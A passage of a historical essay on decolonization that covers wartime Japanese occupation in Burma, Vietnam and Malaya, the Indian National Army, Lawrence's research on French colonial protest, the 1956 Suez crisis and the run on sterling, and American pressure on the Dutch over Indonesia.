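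Aung San served as minister of war in this government while secretly forming an alliance with Burmese communists and socialists against Japan. On 27 March 1945 his troops, by then called the Burma National Army, attacked the Japanese, their nominal allies. British and Indian forces under General William Slim were already winning the campaign. Slim later recalled telling Aung San that he had changed sides only because the British were ahead, and Aung San replying that there would have been little point in joining them otherwise.

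Slim's army retook Rangoon in early May 1945, three months before Japan surrendered, so Burma had no interval without a ruler. That May, London published a plan for up to three years of direct rule by the governor. But Aung San kept his army and his party. The British took some 5,000 of his soldiers into the regular Burmese army, and he enrolled many others in a veterans' militia. In September 1946 the police went on strike, other government employees followed, and a new governor brought Aung San into his executive council. Britain could no longer count on Indian troops to suppress a rising, and in January 1947 Attlee promised Burma independence within a year.

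Vietnam followed a different course because Japan left the French administration in place for most of the war. Historians can therefore separate the loss of prestige from the loss of control. France's reputation was very low after it surrendered to Germany in June 1940 and gave way to Japanese demands for bases a few months later. But when communists led an uprising in the south in November 1940, the French police and army were still functioning, and they crushed it with aircraft, artillery and thousands of arrests.

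On the evening of 9 March 1945 the Japanese, who feared that the French would help an Allied landing, demanded control of the French forces. When the governor did not agree in time, they attacked French garrisons throughout Indochina and soon disarmed or dispersed them. The emperor, Bao Dai, then declared Vietnam independent under Japanese protection, but his government had no army and little authority in the countryside. The Viet Minh, a front that Ho Chi Minh and other communists had founded in 1941, could now set up committees and recruit openly across the northern countryside, because the political police who had kept the communists on the run for fifteen years were gone.

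When Japan surrendered, the Viet Minh had perhaps 5,000 armed men. Its supporters nevertheless took over Hanoi on 19 August after mass demonstrations that the Japanese garrison made little effort to stop, and within days they controlled Hue and Saigon. Bao Dai abdicated, and Ho Chi Minh declared independence on 2 September. Klose, in *Decolonization and Revolution*, notes that Ho deliberately placed the declaration in the tradition of the American and French revolutions. The August Revolution moved quickly because so little was left to overthrow. The Viet Minh had also prepared for such a chance, and rival Vietnamese parties that had not prepared gained much less from the same collapse.

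### The Indian National Army and the naval mutiny

Japan also recruited from the army it had defeated. It captured about 45,000 Indian soldiers in Malaya and Singapore, and by the end of 1942 some 16,000 of them had joined an Indian National Army (INA) under one of their own officers, Mohan Singh. He fell out with the Japanese, who arrested him. In 1943 Subhas Chandra Bose, a former president of the Indian National Congress who had escaped from India to Germany, came to Singapore and rebuilt the force. He also enlisted Indian civilians, many of them Tamil plantation workers. In 1944 several thousand INA soldiers joined a Japanese invasion of north-east India, which the British Indian Army defeated.

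The INA had failed as a military threat. Far more Indian soldiers had fought for Britain than against it, even after Singapore, which is evidence against the view that the defeats destroyed Britain's authority over them. The INA became a danger to British rule only when Britain tried to punish it. In November 1945 the government put three of its officers, a Muslim, a Hindu and a Sikh, on trial together at the Red Fort in Delhi for waging war against the king. Congress organised their defence, and Jawaharlal Nehru was one of the lawyers. Crowds demonstrated in many cities, and men whom wartime censorship had kept little known became national heroes. The court sentenced all three officers to transportation for life. General Claude Auchinleck, the commander-in-chief, cancelled those sentences in January 1946 because he thought enforcing them could provoke disorder in the country and mutiny in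 the army.

The mutiny came in the navy on 18 February, when sailors at a signals school in Bombay refused duty over bad food and a commander's racial abuse. Within days it had spread to about 20,000 men on more than seventy ships and at bases from Karachi to Calcutta. The sailors also demanded the release of the INA prisoners and the withdrawal of Indian troops from Indonesia, where Britain was using them against Sukarno's republic. Civilians in Bombay rioted in support, and troops and police killed more than 200 people. Leaders of Congress and the Muslim League, who wanted to inherit disciplined forces, persuaded the sailors to surrender on 23 February.

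Attlee's cabinet decided in January to send three ministers to India to negotiate a transfer of power, before the naval mutiny began. Some Indian writers credit the INA and the mutineers with driving the British out, and the mutiny certainly made repression look riskier. But the INA trials and the mutiny are better evidence that Britain could no longer rely on Indian forces if the negotiations failed.

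### Why Malaya and Hong Kong went back to British rule

The humiliation of 1942 was not enough to end British rule even in Singapore and the rest of Malaya, where it should have made recovery hardest. British forces reached Penang and Singapore in the first week of September 1945 without fighting, although Japan had some 77,000 troops in Singapore. General Itagaki signed the surrender in Singapore's city hall on 12 September, according to Roots' *World War Two*, a Singapore government heritage page. Hong Kong, which had fallen on Christmas Day 1941, also returned to British rule.

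| Territory | Main local armed force in August 1945 | Time from Japan's surrender to the arrival of Allied troops | Who governed at the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Former PETA soldiers | About six weeks | The republic in much of the interior, the British in the main ports |
| Northern Vietnam | Viet Minh guerrillas | About four weeks for Chinese troops, seven months for French | The Viet Minh, alongside a Chinese occupation army |
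| Burma | Burma National Army | None in most of the country | A British governor |
| Malaya and Singapore | Communist guerrillas with British arms | About three weeks | A British military administration |
| Hong Kong | Communist guerrillas in the countryside | About two weeks | A British military administration |

Malaya had an armed movement and a period without a ruler. Its communist guerrillas, several thousand strong, came out of the jungle in August and ran many small towns for some weeks. Their party's leader, Lai Teck, who had been a British agent before the war, told them to cooperate with the returning British. The guerrillas were mostly Chinese, and their revenge on people who had worked for Japan led to killings between Chinese and Malays. Many Malays therefore preferred the British to a communist government. Most of the guerrillas handed in their weapons in December.

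In Hong Kong the interval was shorter. Franklin Gimson, the British colonial secretary, left his internment camp after the surrender and set up a provisional administration before a British fleet arrived on 30 August. Hong Kong also had no movement ready to govern it as a separate state. The alternative to Britain was China, whose leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted his own forces to accept the Japanese surrender there but gave way when President Truman supported the British.

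These cases are strong evidence against the idea that defeat alone ended European rule. Even occupation and a few ungoverned weeks were not enough without a movement that could claim to represent most of the population and meant to take power. In Burma such a movement succeeded without the ungoverned weeks. Loss of prestige may still have had a slower effect. Lee's contempt for the British did not start a revolt in 1945, but it influenced the politicians Britain had to deal with in Singapore ten years later.

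### Lawrence's evidence from the French empire

In *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism*, the political scientist Adria Lawrence compares a larger group of colonies and asks why people under French rule began to demonstrate for independence when and where they did. Many activists had first asked for equal rights within the French system and turned to independence when France refused. This grievance alone did not produce a mass movement, because the government jailed organisers and broke up protests. In her chapter *Empire Disrupted* (2013), Lawrence argues that mass protest began when something disrupted French authority in the territory itself, such as an invasion, an occupation, or France's own decision to hand over power.

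The clearest evidence comes from the Second World War, when nationalist protest broke out in nine of the eleven French colonies that foreign forces occupied and in none of the twenty-one that stayed under French control. McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues (2015) report these figures in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18*, a set of reviews to which Lawrence replied. The occupiers were not always Japanese. British troops took Madagascar in 1942, and American and British troops landed in Morocco and Algeria that November. That same month, French officials in Morocco reported that Moroccans' attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever". Just over a year later, Moroccans founded the Independence Party, and large demonstrations followed.

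Her comparison bears on the argument about prestige. People in every French colony heard that France had fallen in 1940. If damaged prestige had been enough, protest should have appeared across the empire, including in the twenty-one territories that no one invaded. An invasion might have made French weakness more vivid to those who saw it, but it also disabled the police and gave officials and local allies a reason to stop obeying. The defeat of 1940 had done neither in Dakar or Brazzaville.

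Lawrence also collected monthly records of nationalist events in Morocco from 1934 to 1956. She found that they were more frequent when French authority was disrupted, and that people then preferred large demonstrations to strikes or shop closures. This evidence is useful because it compares Morocco with itself over time, whereas the occupied and unoccupied colonies also differed in other ways. The belligerents invaded strategically important places, and several of these, including Vietnam, Tunisia and Morocco, had nationalist organisations before the war, which probably made protest easier to start once the French lost control. Lawrence did check whether more urban colonies protested sooner and found no clear pattern.

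Paul MacDonald, one of the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, doubts that the argument works for the British Empire. Britain kept India throughout the war but faced a mass movement there immediately afterwards, whereas it lost Malaya but quickly restored its authority. Lawrence answers that the Indian movement had begun long before the war, and that an established movement can continue without a fresh disruption. She adds that nationalists did mobilise in Malaya after the Japanese invasion, even though Britain regained control. Both replies are reasonable, but together they narrow the claim. A disruption helps a mass movement begin, but an existing movement doesn't need one, and a ruler who returns with enough troops may still suppress the movement.

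France did so repeatedly. In May 1945 a nationalist demonstration at Sétif in Algeria turned violent, and 103 Europeans died over the next few days. The army and settlers then killed far more Algerians. Estimates run from about 1,000 to 45,000, and Lawrence reports that most French historians accept 6,000. France also put down a rising in Madagascar that began in 1947. Of the territories where wartime invasion had prompted protest, only Syria and Lebanon became independent at the end of the war. Lawrence says she is explaining protest and not the end of empire, which she does not regard as mainly the work of nationalist movements. Harris Mylonas, the other reviewer, complains that she gives little attention to foreign backers, who he thinks have often produced nationalist movements elsewhere.

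### What the occupations cost

Japan called its conquests the liberation of Asia, and some Burmese and Indonesians at first welcomed its troops. But in Singapore, Japanese soldiers murdered about 280 patients and staff at the Alexandra Military Hospital on 14 and 15 February 1942, according to the National Library Board. In the following weeks the army summoned Chinese men to screening centres and shot those it suspected of hostility to Japan. Estimates of the dead range from 5,000 to 50,000, according to History Today. Lee Kuan Yew was in one of the queues and escaped because a guard let him go to fetch his belongings.

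The occupiers also took labour on a scale that few colonial governments had attempted. Millions of Javanese had to work on roads, airfields and fortifications. Japan shipped perhaps 270,000 of them to other islands and the mainland, and only a minority returned. About 12,000 Allied prisoners and perhaps 90,000 Asian labourers died on the railway that Japan built between Thailand and Burma in 1942 and 1943. Most of these labourers were Burmese, Javanese, or Tamils and Malays from Malaya. Requisitions and the breakdown of transport also caused hunger. Estimates of famine deaths on Java in 1944 and 1945 exceed two million.

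In northern Vietnam the French and Japanese authorities had forced farmers to sell rice at low fixed prices and to plant fibre crops on land that could have grown food. Storms and floods damaged the autumn harvest of 1944. Southern Vietnam had rice to spare, but Allied bombing had cut the railway and sunk much of the coastal shipping, and the army kept its own stocks. Between several hundred thousand and two million people had starved to death by the summer of 1945. The Viet Minh led crowds to break open the granaries, which won it more support in the north than its programme had. The famine was one reason the August Revolution succeeded.

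In *Reconstructing Empire in British and French Africa*, Cooper describes Japan as having dared to play the "empire-game" with the Europeans. In May 1943 an imperial conference in Tokyo secretly decided to keep Malaya and most of Indonesia as Japanese territory for their raw materials. Japan promised the Indonesians independence only sixteen months later, when it was losing the war. Java would have been ruled from Tokyo if Japan had been able to keep its 1942 conquests. Indonesians and Vietnamese had a chance at independence in August 1945 because Japan had expelled their European rulers and then collapsed under attack from the United States and its allies.

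## Suez, 1956: how American pressure forced a withdrawal

In south-east Asia a great-power war coincided with the removal of European officials, so the Japanese conquests provide little evidence of what outside pressure could do without such a war. The Suez crisis is a better test because Britain and France were not fighting any great power in 1956. They chose when to attack Egypt, and their troops were advancing down the Suez Canal when the British government ordered them to stop. The strongest pressure on both countries came from the United States, their main ally, and was mostly financial.

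Egypt was formally independent by 1956, so Britain's failure at Suez did not free a colony. Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882 and recognised its independence in 1922, though Lucas calls that independence nominal in *Divided We Stand*, a history of the crisis that draws on British, American and Israeli records. In 1942 British tanks surrounded King Farouk's palace in Cairo until he accepted the prime minister Britain wanted. Army officers led by Gamal Abdel Nasser overthrew the king in 1952, and the last British troops left their base beside the canal in June 1956. At Suez, Britain was therefore trying to regain control it had only just given up.

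### From the nationalisation to the ceasefire

More than half of Britain's imported oil came through the Suez Canal. A company based in Paris ran the canal, and the British government had owned 44 per cent of its shares since the 1870s. On 19 July 1956 the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan, which was central to Nasser's plans for the Egyptian economy. President Eisenhower's government disliked Nasser's purchase of Soviet arms and his recognition of communist China. On 26 July Nasser told a crowd in Alexandria that Egypt was nationalising the canal company. Egyptian troops moved in when he said the name of Ferdinand de Lesseps, the Frenchman who had built the canal.

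Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, cabled Eisenhower the next morning that they must be ready, as a last resort, to use force. He compared Nasser to Hitler and Mussolini. The French government also wanted Nasser gone because it blamed him for the uprising in Algeria. Eisenhower answered on 31 July that the countries using the canal should first hold a conference. *Down But Not Out* (Brock, 2012), an undergraduate thesis on American diplomacy in the crisis, explains that Eisenhower thought Egypt had a right to nationalise a company on its own soil. He might have accepted force if Nasser had stopped ships from using the canal, but Nasser let them through.

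The conference opened in London on 16 August without Egypt, and eighteen of the governments there backed a plan for international control. On 29 August John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, warned Eisenhower that Britain meant to attack unless Nasser accepted the plan by about 10 September, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the President and the Secretary of State* (1956). Nasser rejected the plan, but more talks followed and Britain put off the attack.

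In late September Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, met Eisenhower in Washington. The British ambassador, Sir Roger Makins, was there and expected Macmillan to say something important about Suez. Makins later told a writer for The Spectator (1996) that neither Macmillan nor Eisenhower mentioned it. Macmillan went home and assured Eden that "Ike will lie doggo", meaning that Eisenhower would keep quiet, though Makins could see no basis for this.

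British, French and Israeli representatives met secretly at Sèvres, outside Paris, from 22 to 24 October. They agreed that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then order both sides to withdraw ten miles from the canal. When Egypt refused, as it was bound to, the two powers would occupy the canal zone and claim to be separating the combatants. Israel invaded Sinai on 29 October. Britain and France issued their ultimatum the next day, and British aircraft began bombing Egyptian airfields on 31 October.

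Egypt responded by sinking ships in the canal, and on 3 November Syrian soldiers blew up pumping stations on the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean. Eden had justified the operation by the need to keep oil moving, but within a week most of the supply had been cut off. Britain and France used their vetoes in the UN Security Council, so the General Assembly took up the matter. On 2 November it voted 64 to 5 for an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

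British and French paratroops landed near Port Said, at the northern end of the canal, on 5 November. That evening the Soviet Union sent threatening notes to London, Paris and Jerusalem. The main force came ashore on the morning of 6 November, while the British cabinet was meeting, and the cabinet decided to cease fire at midnight. By then the invaders held about a third of the canal zone. According to Roberts's *Suez ... The 'betrayal' of Eden*, General Hugh Stockwell had just told London that he could take the rest in 48 hours.

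Eden assumed that the ceasefire had ended the quarrel with Washington, and he hoped to visit at once with Guy Mollet, the French prime minister. The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1956) records that Eisenhower telephoned on 7 November, the day after his re-election, to postpone the visit. The British had meant to keep their troops in Egypt while they bargained over the canal, but the Americans wanted the troops out and got their way four weeks later.

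### How the pressure on sterling worked

Under the system of fixed exchange rates that the Allies designed in 1944, Britain had to keep the pound close to an official value, which had been $2.80 since 1949. In *The Bank on the Market*, a study of the Bank of England's currency dealing, Naef (2022) gives the permitted range as $2.78 to $2.82. When too many people were selling pounds, the Bank used its dollar reserves to buy pounds, which it could do only until the reserves ran out.

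Anyone who expected a devaluation had a good reason to sell pounds. If a trader sold £1 million at $2.80 and Britain then cut the rate to $2.40, he could buy his pounds back for $2.4 million and keep $400,000. If Britain held the rate, he would lose little more than his dealing costs. Businesses could make much the same bet through the timing of their payments. A British importer could pay his American suppliers early, and a foreign customer could put off paying what he owed in pounds. Each of these choices drained dollars from London, and together they could cause the devaluation that people feared.

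Boughton (2001), the official historian of the International Monetary Fund, shows in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* that Britain had a current account surplus throughout 1956 and 1957, meaning it earned more abroad from trade and similar payments than it spent. The danger came from pounds that foreigners already held. Many governments, including those to which Britain still owed wartime debts, kept their national savings in sterling. Britain had promised to hold the pound's value, but foreigners could sell far more pounds than it had dollars to buy back.

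The Bank of England therefore tried to keep its reserves above $2 billion, because it believed traders would take a lower figure as a sign that devaluation was near. The government could have let the pound fall, but it thought the damage would be too great. With the canal shut, Britain had to buy oil from the Americas in dollars, and a weaker pound would have made that oil more expensive. Because other countries held savings in sterling, Britain also had more to lose from devaluation than a state whose currency nobody else used. Devaluation would have reduced the value of those savings and might have broken up the group of countries that traded and saved in sterling.

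Britain's reserves fell by $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November, according to *A War on Two Fronts*, a 2026 essay by eoinaldo, who writes on Irish economic history. The November figure is secure, as The Spectator (1956) printed it on 7 December and called such a loss in a single month unprecedented. The earlier figures are less certain. The magazine counted a fall of more than $600 million over four months, leaving out the dollars Britain had received from the sale of the Trinidad Oil Company, while the essay's figures for three months total $420 million. Either reserves also fell sharply in August, or the essay's September figure includes some of the money from the sale.

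Britain's obvious source of dollars was the International Monetary Fund, which lent to members that had difficulty making foreign payments. The Fund's rules forbade it to finance a "large and sustained" flight of capital, which was roughly what Britain faced. As a founding member, Britain could expect an exception, but only if the United States, the largest member, agreed. On 7 September Sir Edward Bridges, the head of the Treasury, had advised Macmillan that for the sake of the currency Britain must not act alone and needed as much American support as it could get. Macmillan did not properly pass such warnings on to his colleagues. He also let October pass without asking the Fund for money.

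The Americans understood their advantage. On 1 November Dulles told his brother Allen, the head of the CIA, that Britain and France would soon feel economic pressure, as the historian Kunz (1990) reports. Washington declined to lend, and had no need to attack the pound itself. Kunz found that the American government's holdings of sterling fell by only £4 million in the last three months of the year, although Macmillan told the cabinet that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was joining in the selling.

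The United States also held back oil. Officials had a plan to ship oil to Europe from the Americas but did not put it into effect until the end of November, when Britain and France were about to agree to leave. Europe's oil was the first item at the National Security Council on 8 November, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). The shortage and the run on the pound made each other worse, since Britain would have to pay for replacement oil with the same dollars it was using to support the pound.

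Macmillan failed to arrange a meeting with George Humphrey, the American treasury secretary. On 22 November he sent Humphrey a telegram, which The National Archives' *Suez and the United States* reproduces. He blamed the losses on Britain's position as "the major banker for the world" and warned that an economic disaster would be a victory for the communists. He also mentioned that American officials received Britain's reserve figures every week, so Humphrey knew fairly precisely how long Britain could hold out.

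Humphrey replied that help would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Even then, he said, Britain should not expect more than $561 million from the Fund, the most it could draw without a special arrangement. A bigger loan might frighten other members into a run on the Fund.

On 4 December Macmillan would have to announce the November losses, which had taken the reserves below $2 billion. Boughton explains that unless the government could announce a promise of support at the same time, it would have to give up the $2.80 exchange rate. On 3 December, the day Humphrey returned from a short holiday, Britain announced that it would withdraw and set 22 December as the deadline. British representatives then called on Humphrey to learn what support they would get in return. He first repeated his objections to a large loan, then dropped them and proposed that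 Britain take the $561 million at once and arrange a stand-by, meaning a promise of further credit on request, for another $739 million. The total of $1.3 billion was equal to Britain's whole quota in the Fund.

The Fund's board approved the package a week later, and only Egypt abstained. The run had already stopped, because traders could now see that Britain had enough dollars to defend the pound. Humphrey's worry about the Fund's safety had disappeared within hours of the British promise to leave, which suggests that it was mainly a bargaining tactic. The last British and French troops sailed from Port Said on 22 December. Eden resigned in January, and Macmillan succeeded him.

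### When confidence in the pound failed

Currency prices can help show whether traders trusted the pound until the United States refused to help, which would mean that American policy created the crisis. A forward contract fixes the rate at which two people will exchange pounds for dollars at a later date, often three months ahead. Nobody who was sure that the Bank of England would keep the pound above its lower limit of $2.78 would agree to sell pounds forward for much less. In *Suez and Sterling, 1956*, Klug and Smith combined daily forward rates with daily figures for immediate exchange rates and the reserves. They found that the promise to defend the limit had lost credibility as early as July.

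Nasser seized the canal on 26 July, so the doubts had begun within days of the seizure at the latest, three months before the invasion. According to Naef's figures, the Bank had also been selling dollars steadily since 1954. The United States exploited this weakness, which it had not caused, by refusing the one remedy that would have worked quickly. According to Boughton, the losses were slow in October and became a speculative attack after the bombing began. The invasion must have caused part of that change, since it had closed the canal and frightened holders of sterling. But the December package shows that enough American support could stop the run almost immediately, whatever had started it.

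Klug and Smith also found that the Bank reacted strongly to the price of "transferable" sterling in New York. These were pounds that belonged to certain foreigners and traded outside the official market, usually for less. The Bank had no duty to support their price, so Klug and Smith take its reaction as a sign that it wanted to let foreigners exchange pounds freely before long. Naef, who studied 1953 to 1958, also found that the Bank responded to the transferable rate, though it responded about six times as strongly to the official London rate. Britain was trying to restore sterling as a fully international currency in the same months that it went to war without the consent of the United States, on which it relied for financial support.

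Macmillan's part in the ceasefire is more disputed. Alistair Horne, his authorised biographer, wrote that Macmillan told the cabinet on 6 November that the reserves had fallen by £100 million, or $280 million, in a week. Kunz found that the loss for that week was actually $85 million, and that the month's losses did not reach $200 million until 16 November. Britain lost almost exactly $280 million in the whole of November. Kunz concludes that Macmillan knowingly misled his colleagues, because a man of his experience would not have confused pounds with dollars.

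That is possible, but Kunz's own evidence leaves room for doubt. She says that officials gave Macmillan the figure of $85 million on 7 November, the day after the meeting, so he may have been repeating an alarming guess. Accounts of what he said at the meeting also come largely from memoirs and biographies. Other historians think he did not lie about the reserves but still find his reasons for changing his mind unconvincing. He had been among the keenest for war, and American hostility should not have surprised him. Kunz accepts that he was right that the Americans intended to block an IMF loan until Britain stopped fighting.

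An exaggerated figure may therefore have helped to bring about the ceasefire, and fear of future losses certainly did. But the exaggeration cannot explain the withdrawal, because by 3 December the losses were real and Macmillan had no need to inflate them.

### Moscow, the United Nations and opinion at home

The Soviet notes are the main rival explanation for the ceasefire, because they arrived on the night before the cabinet met. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, asked Eden how Britain would feel if a stronger state attacked it with rockets. He sent similar warnings to Mollet and to David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister. He also proposed to Eisenhower that American and Soviet forces stop the war together, but Eisenhower refused.

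Eden wrote in his memoirs that the run on the pound was a worse danger than the Soviet threats. No British prime minister would have liked to admit giving way to Moscow, so his government's conduct is better evidence. British troops stayed in Egypt for more than six weeks after the Soviet notes arrived, and Britain agreed to remove them only when its reserves were running out. London and Paris also tried, without success, to use the Soviet danger to get a meeting with Eisenhower. The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1956) records him discussing "alarming messages" from both on 13 November, which said that Russia was moving into the Middle East and that he was missing the point by refusing to meet them.

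The vote at the United Nations did not stop the invasion either, since the paratroops landed three days after it. But Breuss-Burgess argues in *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You*, a study of international organisations in the crisis, that historians have paid too little attention to such bodies. The resolution gave Humphrey a public standard to hold Britain to, and it let him present American terms as those of most of the world. The Assembly also created a peacekeeping force, proposed by Lester Pearson, who was by now Canada's foreign minister. Eden had claimed to be sending troops to keep two armies apart, so he could say that others were taking over the job. The United Nations made the retreat easier to accept, though it is hard to believe that Britain would have left in December for that reason alone.

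British voters did not force the withdrawal. Opinion was bitterly divided, even within the parties, but History Today's *Anthony Eden and the Suez Crisis* finds that the operation had majority support, though not very convincingly. Suez even helped the Conservatives in the 1959 election. Roberts describes a revisionist view in which disloyal ministers, short-sighted allies and a few Conservative liberals denied Eden a victory that was 48 hours away. Military victory may well have been that close, but two more days of fighting would not have raised the sunken ships or repaired the pipeline, and would have left Britain with fewer dollars to hold a larger part of Egypt.

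France and Israel faced the same American disapproval with less at risk. Boughton notes that neither had a convertible currency, so speculators had little to attack. France had also arranged credit from the Fund in October, before the fighting. Mollet wanted to continue, but his troops were under a British commander in a joint operation, and France stopped when Britain did. Israel had conquered most of Sinai by 5 November and wanted above all to keep its ships safe in the Straits of Tiran, the route to its southern port. It withdrew only after Eisenhower threatened sanctions and gave it assurances about the straits. Its last soldiers left Egypt on 12 March 1957, nearly three months after the British. Britain, the only one of the three that had to defend an international currency, gave way to American pressure most easily, though three countries are too few to prove much.

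### Hungary in the same week

American pressure failed in Hungary that same week. On 23 October a demonstration in Budapest had turned into an uprising against the communist government and the Soviet troops who supported it. Imre Nagy, a reformist communist, became prime minister and announced that Hungary would leave the Soviet alliance. Early on 4 November, the day before British paratroops landed in Egypt, Soviet tanks attacked Budapest, and within a week they had crushed most of the resistance. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled abroad. Nagy's captors hanged him in 1958.

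The General Assembly called on the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, as it had called on Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt, but the Soviet government ignored it. The United States condemned the Soviet attack but sent no troops. According to MacArthur's *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State* (1956), Eisenhower was troubled on 13 November by reports that many Europeans thought the Americans had incited the Hungarians to rebel. American-funded radio stations had certainly encouraged them.

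In both the Suez and Hungarian crises, a large state sent an army into a smaller one, and the United States and most members of the United Nations objected. Eisenhower could make Eden leave Egypt because Britain was his ally and depended on the United States for money, oil and protection. The Soviet Union did not need American loans, and foreign governments did not hold their reserves in roubles. It also had nuclear weapons and an army in eastern Europe too large for the West to challenge without risking a world war. An outside patron's sympathy was therefore of little use to the Hungarians.

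The United States did not act chiefly out of sympathy for Egypt. Lucas found that it privately shared Britain's wish to reduce Nasser's prestige, and that by the autumn of 1956 the two countries were planning together to bring down his government by political and economic means. Egyptians benefited because their opponents disagreed about methods. Eisenhower objected to an open invasion, and this one also made it difficult for him to denounce the Soviet attack on Hungary. He feared, too, that it would drive Arab countries towards Moscow.

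### Did Suez speed up the withdrawal from Africa?

The usual view is that Suez ended Britain's status as a great power. When the New Statesman reprinted Hennessy's *An oral history of Suez* (1987) in April 2026, for the seventieth anniversary year, its introduction stated that the crisis had "confirmed the UK's loss of superpower status". In the 2026 essay, eoinaldo argues more specifically that Britain could no longer fight even a limited war without American financial consent. Eoinaldo also cites the economic historian Sidney Pollard, who thought that Suez revealed how little room the British economy had for imperial adventures, but did not itself shock the economy.

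Brock rejects the idea that Suez was a watershed, arguing that Washington repaired the alliance quickly because it needed Britain in the Middle East, and that Britain kept a good deal of influence there. Later events partly support him. British paratroops went to Jordan in 1958 with American approval, and British forces landed in Kuwait in 1961 to deter Iraq. But Britain took care to have Washington's support both times, as one would expect if eoinaldo is right about consent. Lucas also holds that the Americans replaced Britain as the leading Western power in the eastern Mediterranean.

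The dates of African independence fit poorly with the view that Suez was decisive there. Sudan became independent in January 1956, and France let Morocco and Tunisia go that spring. In September, while the canal crisis was still being discussed at conferences, Britain set Ghana's independence for the following March. Soon after he became prime minister, Macmillan asked officials for something like a profit-and-loss account of each colony, which suggests he was preparing to give some up. They reported that the economic arguments for staying and for leaving were fairly evenly balanced, and no rush to leave followed. Darwin's account of the British timetable shows that in 1959 Britain still had no early date in mind for Kenya, Uganda or Tanganyika.

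Suez may also have had a slower effect on the empire. It put Macmillan in office, and in October 1959 he appointed Iain Macleod, the colonial secretary who hurried East Africa to independence. In April 1957 Macmillan's government announced that it would end conscription, which meant fewer soldiers for colonial wars, although cost and a new reliance on nuclear weapons would probably have led to this anyway. If Hyam is right that international criticism wore down British governments, Suez may also have mattered because it showed ministers what such criticism could do when the United States joined in. But Macleod had more recent troubles to consider. In March 1959 guards at Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death, and in the same month the governor of Nyasaland declared an emergency after widespread unrest. Macleod later said that he had acted as he did because any other policy would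 have led to terrible bloodshed in Africa.

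## Patrons in longer wars: Indonesia, Vietnam and Algeria

American pressure got Britain out of Egypt within weeks, but Egypt already had a government, an army and a seat at the United Nations. Nationalists in Indonesia, Vietnam and Algeria were still fighting for these things, and their wars lasted four to eight years. A common view is that they won by persuading outside states to take their side. Fraser (2013) argues in *Decolonization and the Cold War* that arms and advisers from the Soviet Union, China and Cuba helped speed up the end of empire, as did the diplomacy of new states such as India and Egypt.

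### Indonesia and the threat to Marshall aid

The Dutch government fought for Indonesia because it believed that the Netherlands could not recover from the Second World War without the colony. A 1945 estimate put the colony's prewar contribution to Dutch national income at almost 14 per cent, according to the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of research by the economic historian Pierre van der Eng. In April 1947 the prime minister, Louis Beel, warned that the Netherlands would go bankrupt if it left Indonesia.

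The Dutch and Sukarno's Republic had agreed in 1946 to create an Indonesian federation, but they soon disagreed about what the agreement meant. In July 1947 the Dutch attacked, calling it a "police action", and captured much of the Republic's most productive land. India and Australia brought the war before the Security Council, which called for a ceasefire and set up a Good Offices Committee, with one American member, to help the two sides negotiate.

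The committee gave the Republic regular access to American diplomats. The historian Frances Gouda's *American Visions of the Netherlands East Indies/Indonesia* describes how the first two Americans on the committee, Frank Graham and Coert du Bois, came to sympathise with the Indonesians. Charlton Ogburn, a younger State Department official, toured central Java with Sukarno in the spring of 1948. He saw starving people in the fields, some wearing goatskin and sacking fibre, and blamed the Dutch blockade. His superiors still cared more about the Netherlands' part in Europe's recovery. Under the Marshall Plan, its programme for that recovery, the United States gave the Dutch aid for use both at home and in Indonesia.

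Dutch diplomats told Washington that the Republic was likely to fall to communism, and in February 1948 they sent a long history of Indonesian communism to the State Department, the armed forces and the CIA. The Republic had a chance to answer them on 18 September, when communists and a unit of the Republican army seized the town of Madiun in eastern Java. Two days later the Republic promised to restore its authority "by all means at its command", in a statement that Livengood (1948) forwarded in *The Consul General at Batavia (Livengood) to the Secretary of State*. Sukarno told Indonesians over the radio to choose between him and Musso, the communist leader. An Australian telegram, *Cablegram K167* (1948), reported that government troops had retaken Madiun on 30 September but warned that clearing out the remaining rebels could take two months.

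The Dutch campaign had backfired, because it had helped to convince American officials that communism was a danger in Indonesia, and the Republic had now fought communists without Dutch help. Dean Acheson, who became secretary of state in January 1949, wrote that he was "signally impressed" by how quickly it had done so. *The PKI-FDR Uprising of 1948 and US Policy Regarding the Dutch-Indonesian Dispute* (Mason 2009) calls the rising an important turning point but does not think it was ultimately responsible for the American decision to support the Indonesians. In Mason's view, concern for Europe had made the United States pro-Dutch and later led it to threaten sanctions. Marshall aid to the Dutch in Indonesia continued for almost three months after Madiun fell, which gives his view some support.

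On 19 December 1948 Dutch paratroops landed outside Yogyakarta, the Republic's capital, and captured Sukarno, Hatta and most of their cabinet. The Republican army took to the countryside, and a minister on Sumatra formed an emergency government. The CIA's *Consequences of Dutch "Police Action" in Indonesia* (1949), issued some three weeks later, predicted that the Republic could carry on a guerrilla war for several years. The Netherlands was already spending 19 per cent of its budget on its armed forces, much of it in Indonesia, where the troops could not help defend western Europe.

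The CIA also worried about American standing in Asia. India, Pakistan, Ceylon and Burma had closed their airfields and ports to the Dutch, and the agency warned that an Asian bloc under Indian leadership might turn against the United States as a sponsor of colonial rule. The Office of Naval Intelligence thought the CIA's report should have covered communism more fully. It added that the Dutch had just detained the most capable and pro-American Indonesian leaders, which would help the extremists.

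In late December 1948 the Security Council failed to order a Dutch withdrawal. According to a cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1948), an American official told the Australian ambassador that Britain and France, which both had vetoes, opposed a withdrawal. On 28 January 1949 the Council called for the release of the Republican leaders and the return of their government to Yogyakarta. It also set 1 July 1950 as the deadline for handing over sovereignty, but attached no penalty if the Dutch refused.

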